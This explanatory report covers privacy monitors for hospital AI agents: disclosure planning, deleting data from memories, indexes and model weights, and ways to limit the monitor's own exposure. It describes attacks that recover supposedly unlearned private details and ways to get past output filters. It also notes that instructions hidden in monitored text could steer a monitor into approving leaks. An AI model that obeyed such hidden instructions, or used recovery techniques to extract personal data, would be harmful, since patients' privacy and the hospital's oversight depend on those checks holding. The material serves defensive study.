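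The researchers tested six models on 986 sequences of about six everyday tasks. Planning reduced the share of tasks with a leak by 53–80%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of leak-free tasks rose from 89.5% to 95.0%. The share of leak-free sequences was lower, rising from 52.9% to 75.1%, because small risks accumulate over six tasks (0.95^6 ≈ 0.74). Just telling the model to protect privacy lowered the share of leak-free tasks to 86.3%.

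The planning stage lowered the average score for completing tasks from 0.970 to 0.942 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but from 0.902 to 0.716 with DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini failed 240 tasks that it had completed without planning, and 201 of these involved no leak with or without planning, so failing them did not improve privacy. Usually the agent had left out something the task required. Planning also made Gemini take about 3.9 times as long.

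Of 200 remaining Gemini leaks that the researchers traced, 90% began in the first two steps, where the planner rates the data and decides what to include. About half of the 200 involved more detail than necessary, such as a full street address when the recipient only wanted to confirm a ZIP code. Others came from underestimating what the recipient could find out. "Medical hardship" is vague to most people, but a hospital's debt collector could look up the clinical records behind it.

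Asking the user can settle doubtful cases, but some models ask far too often. GPT-5.4 asked on 89.4% of tasks. 98.2% of its sequences passed if user-approved disclosures counted as acceptable, and 69.9% if they didn't. However, the user in these tests was another language model that approved most plans. Real users who were asked on nine tasks out of ten might soon approve requests without reading them.

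The approved plan is also only guidance, so the agent carrying it out can still disclose something else. A hospital could add an interceptor that compares each outgoing message with the plan's list of permitted data. The interceptor would have to recognise paraphrases, but it would not need to decide what Tom's colleague may know.

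## Deleting data that another AI holds

Blocking a disclosure does not delete the data. Suppose Tom Walsh once told the hospital's scheduling assistant, "I can't do Tuesdays, I have chemotherapy until June," and now asks the hospital to erase that message. The hospital has to keep his medical chart, but it has no reason to keep the message and agrees to delete it. The monitor has to find and delete every copy and give the hospital evidence that the copies are gone. How much of this it can do depends on where the copies are.

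| Place | Can a monitor find the data? | Can it delete the data? | Can it prove the data is gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Yes, by Tom's user number | Yes | Only once the freed space is overwritten |
| Search index and embeddings | Yes, if entries link to their source | Yes, by rebuilding the index | Only once old index files are gone |
| Agent memory | Partly, because summaries reword it | Yes, once found | Only with a full record of what each summary drew on |
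| Caches | Usually | Yes, or it can wait for them to expire | Usually |
| Logs | Partly, because they contain free text | Usually | Partly |
| Backups | By date, rarely by record | Rarely before they expire | Once the last one expires |
| Fine-tuned weights | No, it can only test for traces | By retraining without the data | Only after retraining |
| Base-model weights | No, it can only test for traces | No, only the vendor can try | No |

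### From the database to the backups

The database row is the easiest copy to delete, but databases often mark the space as free and leave the text until something overwrites it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports a worse problem in mem0, an open-source tool that gives agents long-term memory. When a user deletes a memory, mem0 writes the old text into a separate history table, so a monitor that checked only the memory itself would report a successful deletion.

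A search index may hold embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning so that software can find related passages. Ameur and colleagues cite research showing that much of the original text can be recovered from embeddings, even though they look anonymous. Some index files also keep embeddings that the software has marked as deleted, so rebuilding the index is safer than removing a single entry.

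Agent memory is harder to delete because a model wrote much of it. Tom's message may have become "Tom is in treatment this spring" in a weekly summary. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most designs for forgetting only lower the rank of old records, so the right query can still retrieve them. Tools that let users delete a memory remove the item on the screen but not the summaries made from it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users can delete a whole conversation but not one message in it, and that removing something from the memory summary may leave it in the chat history.

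*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent can still disclose after such a deletion. The researchers gave an agent an invented secret, let the software build a summary, deleted the original record and asked for the secret. Qwen2.5-7B disclosed it in about two thirds of cases, while a matched agent that had never received the secret disclosed it in none. The high rate is unsurprising because the summary copied the records word for word and the deletion was designed to leave it in place.

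In a more worrying variant of the test, the complete secret no longer appeared anywhere, but its parts remained in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the secret in 62–99% of cases, although a monitor searching for it would have found nothing. Removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record stopped all recovery in the settings tested. But the benchmark had a complete list of each summary's sources, which a hospital's system may not have.

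Questioning the agent is still a useful check after a deletion, as long as the monitor reads the whole reply. In some of these tests, the model revealed the secret in a field the scoring software didn't read, so the software recorded the attempt to recover it as a failure.

Caches usually expire quickly. Logs last longer, and a search for Tom's name won't find a line that calls him "the Tuesday chemo patient". Engineers often can't edit a single record in a backup, so the hospital has to wait for the backup to expire. Until then, it needs a list of deleted record numbers so it can repeat the deletions if it restores the backup.

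### Destroying the key instead of the copies

Ameur and colleagues designed a system called Linera that makes copies unreadable without having to find them. It encrypts every message and memory with its own key. The key to a memory depends on the keys to everything the model could read when it wrote that memory. If a summary drew on Tom's message and one other, its key is

k(summary) = H(k(Tom's message), k(other message), r)

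where H is a one-way function and r is a value specific to the summary. Once the system has destroyed the ability to compute the key to Tom's message, nobody can compute the key to the summary either. This also covers anything later written from the summary, and the encrypted copies in last night's backup.

In the largest test, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the memory for ten long conversations, and an attacker then obtained every file and all current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets that were supposed to be deleted. When each item had an independent key, the attacker could still recover 67, because the key to a summary still worked after the key to the original message was gone. With Linera, the attacker recovered none.

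Linera also destroys any summary the model wrote while it could read the deleted message, even if the summary never mentioned that message. If users delete a random share p of their messages, a summary drawn from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. When p is 1%, that is 96% for a summary of four messages and 27% for one of 130. In the test, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of the memories written from four-message windows and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions. The model can write new summaries from the surviving messages, which takes one call for each affected window or session.

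Linera doesn't help if Tom mentioned his treatment in a second message that he forgot to list, if an agent had already emailed the summary to someone, or if a model was trained on the message.

### Retraining without the data

Suppose the hospital has used old messages to train a model that predicts who will miss an appointment. The most reliable way to remove Tom's message from it is to delete the message from the training data and retrain the model. Shrishak recommends this for small models in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, but notes that it is very expensive for large ones. Shrishak wrote the report for the EDPB in March 2024, and the board published it in January 2025, though the views are the author's own.

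Exact unlearning methods aim for the same result without retraining everything. Shrishak calls SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, and Aggregated) the best-known approach. It works as follows:

1. The hospital divides the training data into shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. It can also add the data in slices and save the model after each one, so that later retraining can start partway through.
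3. The system combines the models' predictions, for example by a vote.
4. When Tom asks for erasure, the hospital deletes his record and retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

If training on all the data costs €10,000 and there are 20 equal shards, retraining one costs about €500. Handling 20 requests one at a time would cost as much as training everything again. If the hospital handled them together, and the records were spread randomly, it would have to retrain an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95^20) ≈ 12.8 shards, for about €6,400. Fifty requests would affect an average of 18.5 shards and cost about €9,200. SISA therefore saves most when requests are rare, or when the hospital can put the records that people are most likely to want deleted in the same shard, as Shrishak suggests.

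A monitor can verify this kind of deletion by checking which records went into the new training run, without having to infer anything from the model's answers. However, the hospital must have chosen SISA before it first trained the model. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which may make it less accurate. Voting suits a yes-or-no prediction much better than a chatbot's reply. The vendor's base model was probably trained as a single unit, and if so, SISA doesn't help.

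### Adjusting the weights instead

Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and changes its weights. Ordinary training makes the correct next token more likely. A common unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the reverse for the data to be forgotten, usually with a second term that keeps the model useful for everything else:

objective = average error on the data to forget + λ × how well the model keeps its other behaviour

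The training software raises this objective, and λ sets how much weight the other behaviour gets. Another method trains the model to answer "I don't know" when asked for the forgotten detail.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether five such methods remove private details or only hide them. The researchers invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number. They trained two models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, until both could reproduce every detail exactly, and then tried to remove some of the details with each method.

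If a forgotten postcode begins with K, gradient ascent may have made K the least likely of all 26 letters. The team's recovery method therefore chose the least likely letter or digit at each position. After one version of gradient ascent, DeepSeek-7B answered questions about forgotten postcodes with nonsense, but this method recovered nearly 97% of the postcode characters. The result is striking, but it comes from 20 questions about only five people, so the percentage is not a precise estimate.

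For the models trained to say "I don't know", the team did the opposite and chose the most likely valid character. The table shows the average error, so a lower figure means the team recovered more of the private data.

| Detail | Error when asked normally | Error after the recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

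Negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, resisted these attempts better. But when the team searched through many likely postcodes, the best match was still closer to the correct one than the best of the same number of random guesses.

The most convincing part of the study is its control, a model trained from the start without the details the others were meant to forget. The least-likely-character method recovered nothing meaningful from it, so the other models must have retained traces of the data. The method needs the model's probabilities for every token and the opening words of the answer, so a patient typing into the hospital's chatbot couldn't use it, but anyone who can download the weights could.

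### Why deletion from weights is hard to verify

Simpler methods can recover some forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists earlier studies in which rephrasing a question or translating it into another language was enough. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds that models can often infer a removed fact from related ones. For example, removing the word "chemotherapy" achieves little if the model still retains the fact that Tom visits the oncology ward every Tuesday. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) finds that unlearning one record left in place much of what a language model had learned from similar records.

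Deleted data can return when a company quantizes a model, a routine step that stores the model's weights with less precision so that it costs less to run. Unlearning may change each weight so slightly that rounding cancels the change. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) cites an earlier finding that quantization increased retention of forgotten knowledge by up to four times.

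Quantization doesn't consistently restore forgotten data, though. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised a model's score for reciting forgotten news articles from 1.10 to 5.79, but the score for books barely changed. Hu and colleagues found that quantization alone recovered little private information. If the hospital will run the compressed version, a monitor should at least test that version.

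An auditor with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activations. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained a simple classifier on these activations. After every major unlearning method they tried, the classifier could still identify which texts the model was supposed to have forgotten. This is evidence that traces remain, but it doesn't mean that someone could extract Tom's message from the weights.

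A more common check is a membership test, which is meant to determine whether a given text was in the training data. Goel and colleagues point out that these tests sometimes do little better than chance on large language models. If a test couldn't detect Tom's message before unlearning, its failure to detect the message afterwards doesn't show that the unlearning worked.

Recovery tests can also overstate how much a model has kept. *Representational Inertia* (2026) restored forgotten knowledge by inserting activations from the original model into the unlearned one. The paper acknowledges that the original may have supplied the knowledge, although a separate test using only the unlearned model recovered part of it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) proposes a fairer comparison for relearning tests, in which the auditor gives the same extra training to the unlearned model and to one that never had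 the data, then checks which learns the facts faster. But almost no hospital could obtain a version of its vendor's base model trained without Tom's data.

### Why an output filter does not erase anything

The hospital could instead filter the model's replies to block any mention of Tom's treatment. This is quick and cheap, and may prevent most accidental disclosures. But the weights don't change, so the model can still reveal the data if someone turns the filter off, runs the model without it, or gets an answer in a form that the filter doesn't recognise. Shrishak warns that controls on outputs are easy to circumvent, especially when users have the model's weights.

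A filter also needs a record of what to block. Saleh and colleagues' filter, which checks text before an agent saves it to memory, stores a keyed code computed from the secret instead of the secret itself. This is better for privacy, but the filter recognises only exact matches, so it would miss the secret if the capitalisation or spacing changed. The filter stopped agents from saving the secret again but did not affect copies already in memory.

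### When the model itself contains personal data

Whether the hospital has to deal with the weights depends partly on whether they count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator requested, says that a trained model is not necessarily anonymous just because it contains only numbers. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and regulators have to judge each model separately.

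A model counts as anonymous only if, for everyone whose data went into it, there is an insignificant risk that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model or that ordinary queries could produce it, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand stronger attacks than one that only hospital staff can reach. A model designed to provide personal data it was trained on, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

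By this standard, an output filter can help keep queries from revealing personal data, but the EDPB notes that such measures may not affect direct extraction from the model. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If the hospital claims that its model is anonymous but can't document why, the regulator may find that the hospital has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

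The opinion lists unlearning, which it describes as techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", among the extra safeguards a company might offer. It doesn't state that these techniques satisfy an erasure request. If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. A hospital that uses a vendor's model should make an appropriate check that the vendor didn't develop it unlawfully.

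### When deletion is the mistake

An automatic deletion can also be wrong. On the cancer notes in Texas, up to 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flags were false alarms, and the hospital can't undo the deletion of a record's only copy. Linera would make such an error worse, because it would also destroy everything written from that record and make the backups useless.

Deleting data in line with privacy rules can be unlawful if a court has ordered that the data be kept. On 13 May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to search them for copies of its articles. The order covered even temporary chats, and also output from the interface that businesses use, which OpenAI normally kept for 30 days (Willison, 2025). A monitor that kept enforcing the 30-day limit would have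 destroyed evidence.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that the company put the data covered by the order in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. The order didn't apply to the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities, or to businesses with agreements under which OpenAI never stored their data. On whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said that it had to follow the law but that the demand didn't meet its privacy standards.

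OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that Judge Ona Wang confirmed this in an order of 9 October. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the two sides had agreed to the change. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving output from certain accounts.

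The dispute over deleted logs continued in July 2026, when the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. A lawyer for several newspapers accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence", as quoted in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the alleged misconduct included deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. These are one side's accusations, but they show why a hospital should record which rule led to each deletion and who approved it.

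### Quarantine before deletion

A safer design separates the decision to stop using data from the decision to destroy it. OpenAI's normal process for consumer chats has this form. A deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. A hospital's monitor could work in a similar way:

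1. It moves the flagged record to a restricted store, so that neither the agents nor the search index can use it.
2. It checks the record against a list of court orders, legal claims and retention periods, which the hospital's lawyers maintain.
3. A person confirms the deletion or restores the record before a fixed deadline.
4. The monitor traces what the agents wrote from the record, deletes or rebuilds those copies, and then deletes the original.
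5. It searches the remaining stores and questions the agents to see whether the data is still there.

The disadvantage is that the data exists for longer, so a hacker who breaks into the restricted store could still steal it. Tom's request also isn't complete until the final deletion, and the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay. The quarantine therefore needs a firm deadline, because without one the hospital could keep his data indefinitely.

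The monitor can immediately delete caches, embeddings and most summaries, because the hospital can rebuild them from the original if the alarm was false. It should reserve quarantine for originals and anything else that exists only once.

Deleting data from model weights is awkward because engineers will want to keep the old version of the model until they know that the new one works, and the old version still contains the data they were trying to remove. The hospital should restrict access to the old version and set a date for deleting it.

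## Limiting what the monitor can see and keep

To stop the scheduling assistant from telling a colleague about Tom Walsh's chemotherapy, the hospital's monitor has to read the message about his chemotherapy. It then holds the same private information as the assistant. It probably holds more than any single agent, because each agent sees only its own work while the monitor reads what passes between scheduling, billing and oncology. The monitor adds four exposures:

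- If an outside company runs the monitor's model, every message it checks goes to that company. A message between two hospital agents then leaves the hospital because of the privacy check.
- An alert that quotes the offending sentence puts Tom's diagnosis in an inbox or a ticket, where more people may read it than would have read the original. The monitor's logs can do the same.
- Staff who tune the monitor or investigate its alarms see messages that nobody meant for them.
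- Text that the monitor reads may contain hidden instructions addressed to it. These could steer it into approving a disclosure or copying private details into an alert.

Restricting what the monitor can write limits the damage from hidden instructions, though it doesn't prevent wrong verdicts. A monitor that answers only SAFE or BLOCKED reveals at most one bit of information per message. An alert that names one of eight categories and one of seven channels reveals at most log₂(56) ≈ 5.8 bits, which is too little to spell out a diagnosis. A monitor that explains its decisions in free text has no such limit.

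### Running the monitor locally

If the monitor runs on the hospital's own computers, no outside company has to read the messages. Privacy Filter is small enough to run there. OpenAI says it accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, enough for a long medical chart.

A local monitor still reads everything, and the hospital still needs controls on its logs and staff. The hospital also has to maintain the software and accept a small model's accuracy, which for Privacy Filter varies widely between kinds of text. Local monitoring depends on the hospital protecting its computers at least as well as a specialist provider would, and a small clinic may not.

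### Showing the monitor less

The monitor can do some checks without seeing the data itself. For example, if a scheduling request is allowed to contain only a name and appointment preferences, the monitor can read the list of fields and block any request that includes "diagnosis", without learning what the diagnosis is. This check is very easy to run, but it works only if each value is in the right field, so it would miss a mention of chemotherapy in a comments box.

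For free text, a small local monitor could handle most messages and send questions about the difficult ones to a stronger outside model, leaving out private details. In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a local coding agent to do something similar. The agent learned to describe private items by role and type instead of naming them. To create training examples, the team had another model rewrite the agent's questions, and kept a rewrite only if it disclosed fewer private names and the agent still fixed the software after receiving the answer.

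Training reduced the average number of private names per question from 4.42 to 1.20. The trained agent fixed 37.6% of the software problems with consultations and 36.2% without them, compared with 25.3% for the untrained agent working alone, so very little of the improvement came from the consultations.

Telling the untrained agent to protect privacy made it ask fewer questions, but the average question disclosed no less. Jiang and colleagues call this "privacy by silence". A monitor that did the same would appear to protect privacy while deciding difficult cases without help. In a hospital, the local model could ask, "May a scheduler tell a billing clerk why a patient is absent?" That question contains no patient data, but a small model might leave out a fact that would change the answer, such as the patient's consent.

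### Replacing values with placeholders

The hospital can also send the message itself with the identifying values replaced. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes software that does this for agents whose language model runs at an outside provider. The software runs on the user's computer and rewrites the text before the provider receives it.

The file path "/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf", for example, reveals a user, a company and a possible layoff. SlotGuard changes it to "[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf", which still shows the model that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. It replaces passwords and access keys with invented values in the same format. A local table records what each substitute stands for. When the model tries to open the file, SlotGuard checks that the placeholder is genuine and restores the real path on the user's computer.

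The agent's success depends heavily on preserving the structure. On 200 tasks, four models succeeded 93.5–100% of the time with the original text and 89.5–100% with SlotGuard. With ordinary redaction, which also removed the structure, all four succeeded on 2.5%. The rewriting took a median of about 0.014 ms per turn. An optional local model that looks for sensitive names without a recognisable format took 742 ms.

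SlotGuard removed every sensitive part of 9,229 file paths and leaked none of 852 planted credentials, but these were synthetic examples in which the researchers had marked what was sensitive. One of 24 deliberately difficult inputs got through. Xia and Park don't claim full anonymity, because the details SlotGuard preserves and the surrounding text can still reveal information. They also assume the local computer is trustworthy, and that the provider may keep what it receives but otherwise runs the model correctly.

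Placeholders suit a monitor that judges context, because it usually needs people's roles, not their names. For example, it can judge whether "PATIENT_4 has chemotherapy on Tuesdays" should go to a billing colleague without knowing who the patient is. The outside monitor still learns that some patient has chemotherapy. The masked message also remains personal data for the hospital, which has the table matching placeholders to names. Under a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the message is personal data for the monitor's provider only if the provider could realistically work out who the patient is.

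### Secure hardware and encrypted computation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the cloud company's administrators can't read. A hospital could use one for an outside monitor as follows:

1. The processor loads the monitor and encrypts the memory it uses.
2. The processor signs a fingerprint of the loaded software. This is called remote attestation.
3. The hospital's computer compares the fingerprint with that of a version the hospital trusts. It sends the messages only if they match.

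The monitor still reads the complete text. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it protects privacy, since a version that logged every message would also have a valid fingerprint. Someone therefore has to inspect the software again after each update. The hospital also has to trust the processor's manufacturer and assume that attackers can't infer the data from clues such as timing.

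In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work in this area, Tetali lists updates, incidents and customers' appeals among the unsolved problems. The OpenPCC standard, described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership*, also hides who sent a request, because payment records and timing can identify a customer even if the text is unreadable.

Computation on encrypted data goes further, because the monitor never has the readable text. In some encryption schemes, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted form of their sum:

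E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b)

Suppose the hospital's software records three facts about a message as 1 or 0. The message contains a diagnosis (1) and a record number (1), and it isn't going to the treating doctor (0). The hospital encrypts these numbers and sends them to an outside monitor, which gives the facts weights of 5, 3 and −8:

E(1)⁵ × E(1)³ × E(0)⁻⁸ = E(5 + 3 + 0) = E(8)

The hospital decrypts the score of 8 and blocks the message because its limit is 4. The monitor's provider learns neither the facts nor the score. But the hospital first had to do the difficult part, finding the diagnosis. A language model could in principle find it in encrypted text, but this is usually several orders of magnitude slower than working on plain text, which makes checking every message impractical.

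### Reporting only totals

The hospital may also want to know how often its agents send diagnoses to schedulers. An answer such as "in 3% of requests" doesn't reveal anything about Tom. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to answer such questions about conversations with Claude without having people read them:

1. A model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
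2. Software groups similar conversations and discards groups with too few conversations or users.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks these summaries and removes any groups whose summaries still contain private information.

Analysts see only the remaining summaries and the counts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. In a test with nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio's categories were 94% accurate, and an audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which Anthropic then banned. This kind of coordination may not be visible in any single conversation.

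Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let three outside research groups use it. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only summaries and counts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

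The safety of such summaries is still disputed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could extract medical histories from up to 65% of the synthetic medical chats targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers attacks of this general kind possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't adequately rule out their attack.

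Counts can reveal individuals too. In Anthropic's example, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium. Anyone can work out that exactly one conversation was in the suppressed "high" category.

Tamkin and colleagues didn't offer a mathematical guarantee, because it is difficult to give one for summaries in free text. *Urania* (2025) does offer one, called differential privacy. A language model extracts keywords, and the system groups the conversations and releases the results using methods that limit the influence of any single record. If D and D′ are collections that differ by one record, then for any set of possible reports S,

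Pr[report from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[report from D′ is in S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including Tom's conversation can make any particular result at most about 10.5% more likely. This limit holds even if the language model fails to remove his name from the keywords, whereas Clio depends on its models to leave such details out. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes Google's use of this method on requests to its image generator. The analysts couldn't view individual images or conversations.

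This protection also hides rare events. If one faulty workflow disclosed two patients' diagnoses, a report with strong differential privacy should look almost the same as it would have without those disclosures. The hospital can't use totals to block a message or to learn that it should contact Tom, so totals can only supplement a monitor that checks individual messages.

Mistakes in the totals are also hard to notice. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can misclassify conversations and that nobody can read the conversations to check. A model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one even where there is none. A hospital should therefore allow "no disclosure" as an answer and test its questions on messages that staff may read.

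### Keeping records or keeping nothing

Keeping the messages its monitor checked can help the hospital quickly work out whose data leaked in a breach, show a regulator that a verdict was reasonable, or find a leak spread over several weeks. But every saved message is another copy that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. A log containing only the time, message number, rule and verdict serves many of the same purposes, as long as the hospital can still find the original message.

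AI providers have the same conflict over misuse of their models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, so Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for at least 30 days. These include Claude Fable 5.2 and every other Fable and Mythos model since June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded in August with a system meant to detect such patterns without keeping business customers' data.

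A provider's terms matter to a hospital that uses the provider's model as its monitor. Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's corresponding page describe the following arrangements for software that calls the companies' models directly.

| Arrangement | What the provider keeps | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
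| OpenAI, zero data retention | No prompts or replies in those logs | Needs approval; OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted prompts and replies | No human review unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Content flagged as a possible violation of its rules | OpenAI's staff may read it |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | No prompts or replies after it returns the answer | Needs approval; flagged content may stay for up to two years |
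| Anthropic, Covered Models | Prompts and replies for at least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties; some customers have a temporary exemption |

OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and move a customer to Private Retention or Safety Retention after giving written notice. At Anthropic, an eligible hospital can have zero retention with older Claude models. An older model may be good enough for a monitor, so choosing the most capable one could reduce privacy for little benefit.

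Retention also depends on how the hospital calls the model. A monitor that reads the day's logs overnight would naturally use batch processing, which is cheaper, but neither company offers zero retention for it. Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days and doesn't block batch processing for customers with zero retention, so an engineer could lose the protection without noticing. Anthropic also stores the templates that define a reply's format for up to 24 hours, and warns customers not to put patient information in them.

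Both companies are now moving the stored records to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests and reports only the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the rollout began on 22 September. When a classifier flags an exchange or the system samples it, the system encrypts the exchange and saves it in the customer's cloud storage for 30 days. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

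Anthropic's counterpart, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Under either scheme, the hospital would have to protect a month of sensitive exchanges and respond to the alerts itself. "Zero retention" here means the provider doesn't keep the data, although its automated systems still process it.

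### The contract and the impact assessment

An outside company that runs the monitor on the hospital's behalf is normally a processor under the GDPR. Article 28 allows the hospital to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it requires a contract. The contract has to state which data the company handles, for what purpose and for how long. It must also commit the company to:

- following the hospital's documented instructions and keeping the data secure and confidential
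- obtaining the hospital's authorisation before passing data to another processor
- helping the hospital respond to requests such as Tom's demand for erasure
- deleting or returning the data when the service ends
- giving the hospital the information it needs to check compliance, including through audits.

The hospital first has to identify which company is its data processor. Anthropic is the processor for its own service, but Amazon is the processor if the hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

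A provider's safety checks complicate this arrangement. A processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data counts as a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. A provider that keeps a flagged message to enforce its own rules is arguably using it for its own purpose. The hospital's lawyers should settle whether this makes the provider a controller before any messages are flagged.

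Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people, and specifically mentions large-scale use of health data. A monitor that reads all of a hospital's internal messages almost certainly needs one. The assessment has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures to address those risks. For a monitor, that means comparing the leaks it should prevent with the exposure it creates. If checking field names would prevent most of the leaks, the hospital would struggle to justify sending every message to an outside company. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the hospital must consult the regulator before starting.

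### Scanning private messages in Europe

The best-known dispute over this trade-off concerns images of child sexual abuse. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for such images and for adults grooming children. The orders could cover end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. Such a service would probably have to check messages on users' devices before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning.

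Supporters of scanning, including many child protection groups and police forces, argue that without it, encryption hides serious crimes from everyone who could stop them, and that victims suffer again each time someone shares images of their abuse. They say software can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, without anyone reading ordinary conversations or breaking the encryption. They also point out that companies already scan for spam and malicious links.

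Many cryptographers, civil liberties groups and messaging companies oppose the proposal. They argue that a message isn't private if software inspects it for the authorities before sending it, and that the law would do this to millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. A later government could add political material to the search list, and hackers could attack the scanner. In 2022 the EU's data protection authorities warned that the proposal could lead to general and indiscriminate scanning of almost all electronic communications.

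Part of the disagreement depends on what the scanner looks for. Suppose a service carries a billion messages a day, 1,000 of them illegal. A classifier that catches 99% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legal ones would find 990 illegal messages and raise about a million false alarms. If matching against fingerprints of known images wrongly flagged only one legal message in a billion, it would raise about one false alarm a day. The case for scanning is therefore much stronger for known images than for new images or grooming, which require a model to interpret the content. Still, better accuracy doesn't resolve the objection to searching everyone's messages.

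The European Parliament's position of November 2023 limited scanning to people or groups under suspicion and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025, the member states' governments agreed on a position that dropped mandatory scanning but let companies continue to scan voluntarily. Some opponents still objected because companies could scan people who weren't under suspicion.

The dispute also shows the limits of local monitoring. A scanner on a phone can keep nearly all messages on the device and still be intrusive, because someone else decides what it searches for and who receives its reports. A hospital has a stronger case for checking its own agents' messages, but its staff and patients can reasonably ask what the monitor searches for and who receives its reports.

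### One design from start to finish

Suppose the scheduling assistant drafts this reply to Tom's colleague: "Tom Walsh can't meet on Tuesday because he has chemotherapy until June." A hospital could check it as follows:

1. Software on the hospital's network adds the recipient's role, a billing colleague, and the task, which is to arrange a meeting.
2. Fixed rules and a small local model decide the clear cases. They release a message that gives only a name and a time, and block one that contains a whole medical chart.
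3. If the local model is unsure about Tom's message, a local filter replaces his name with PATIENT_4. The table that links the two stays on the hospital's network.
4. The software sends the masked sentence, the role and the task to a stronger outside model with zero retention. That model can answer only ALLOW, SHORTEN or BLOCK.
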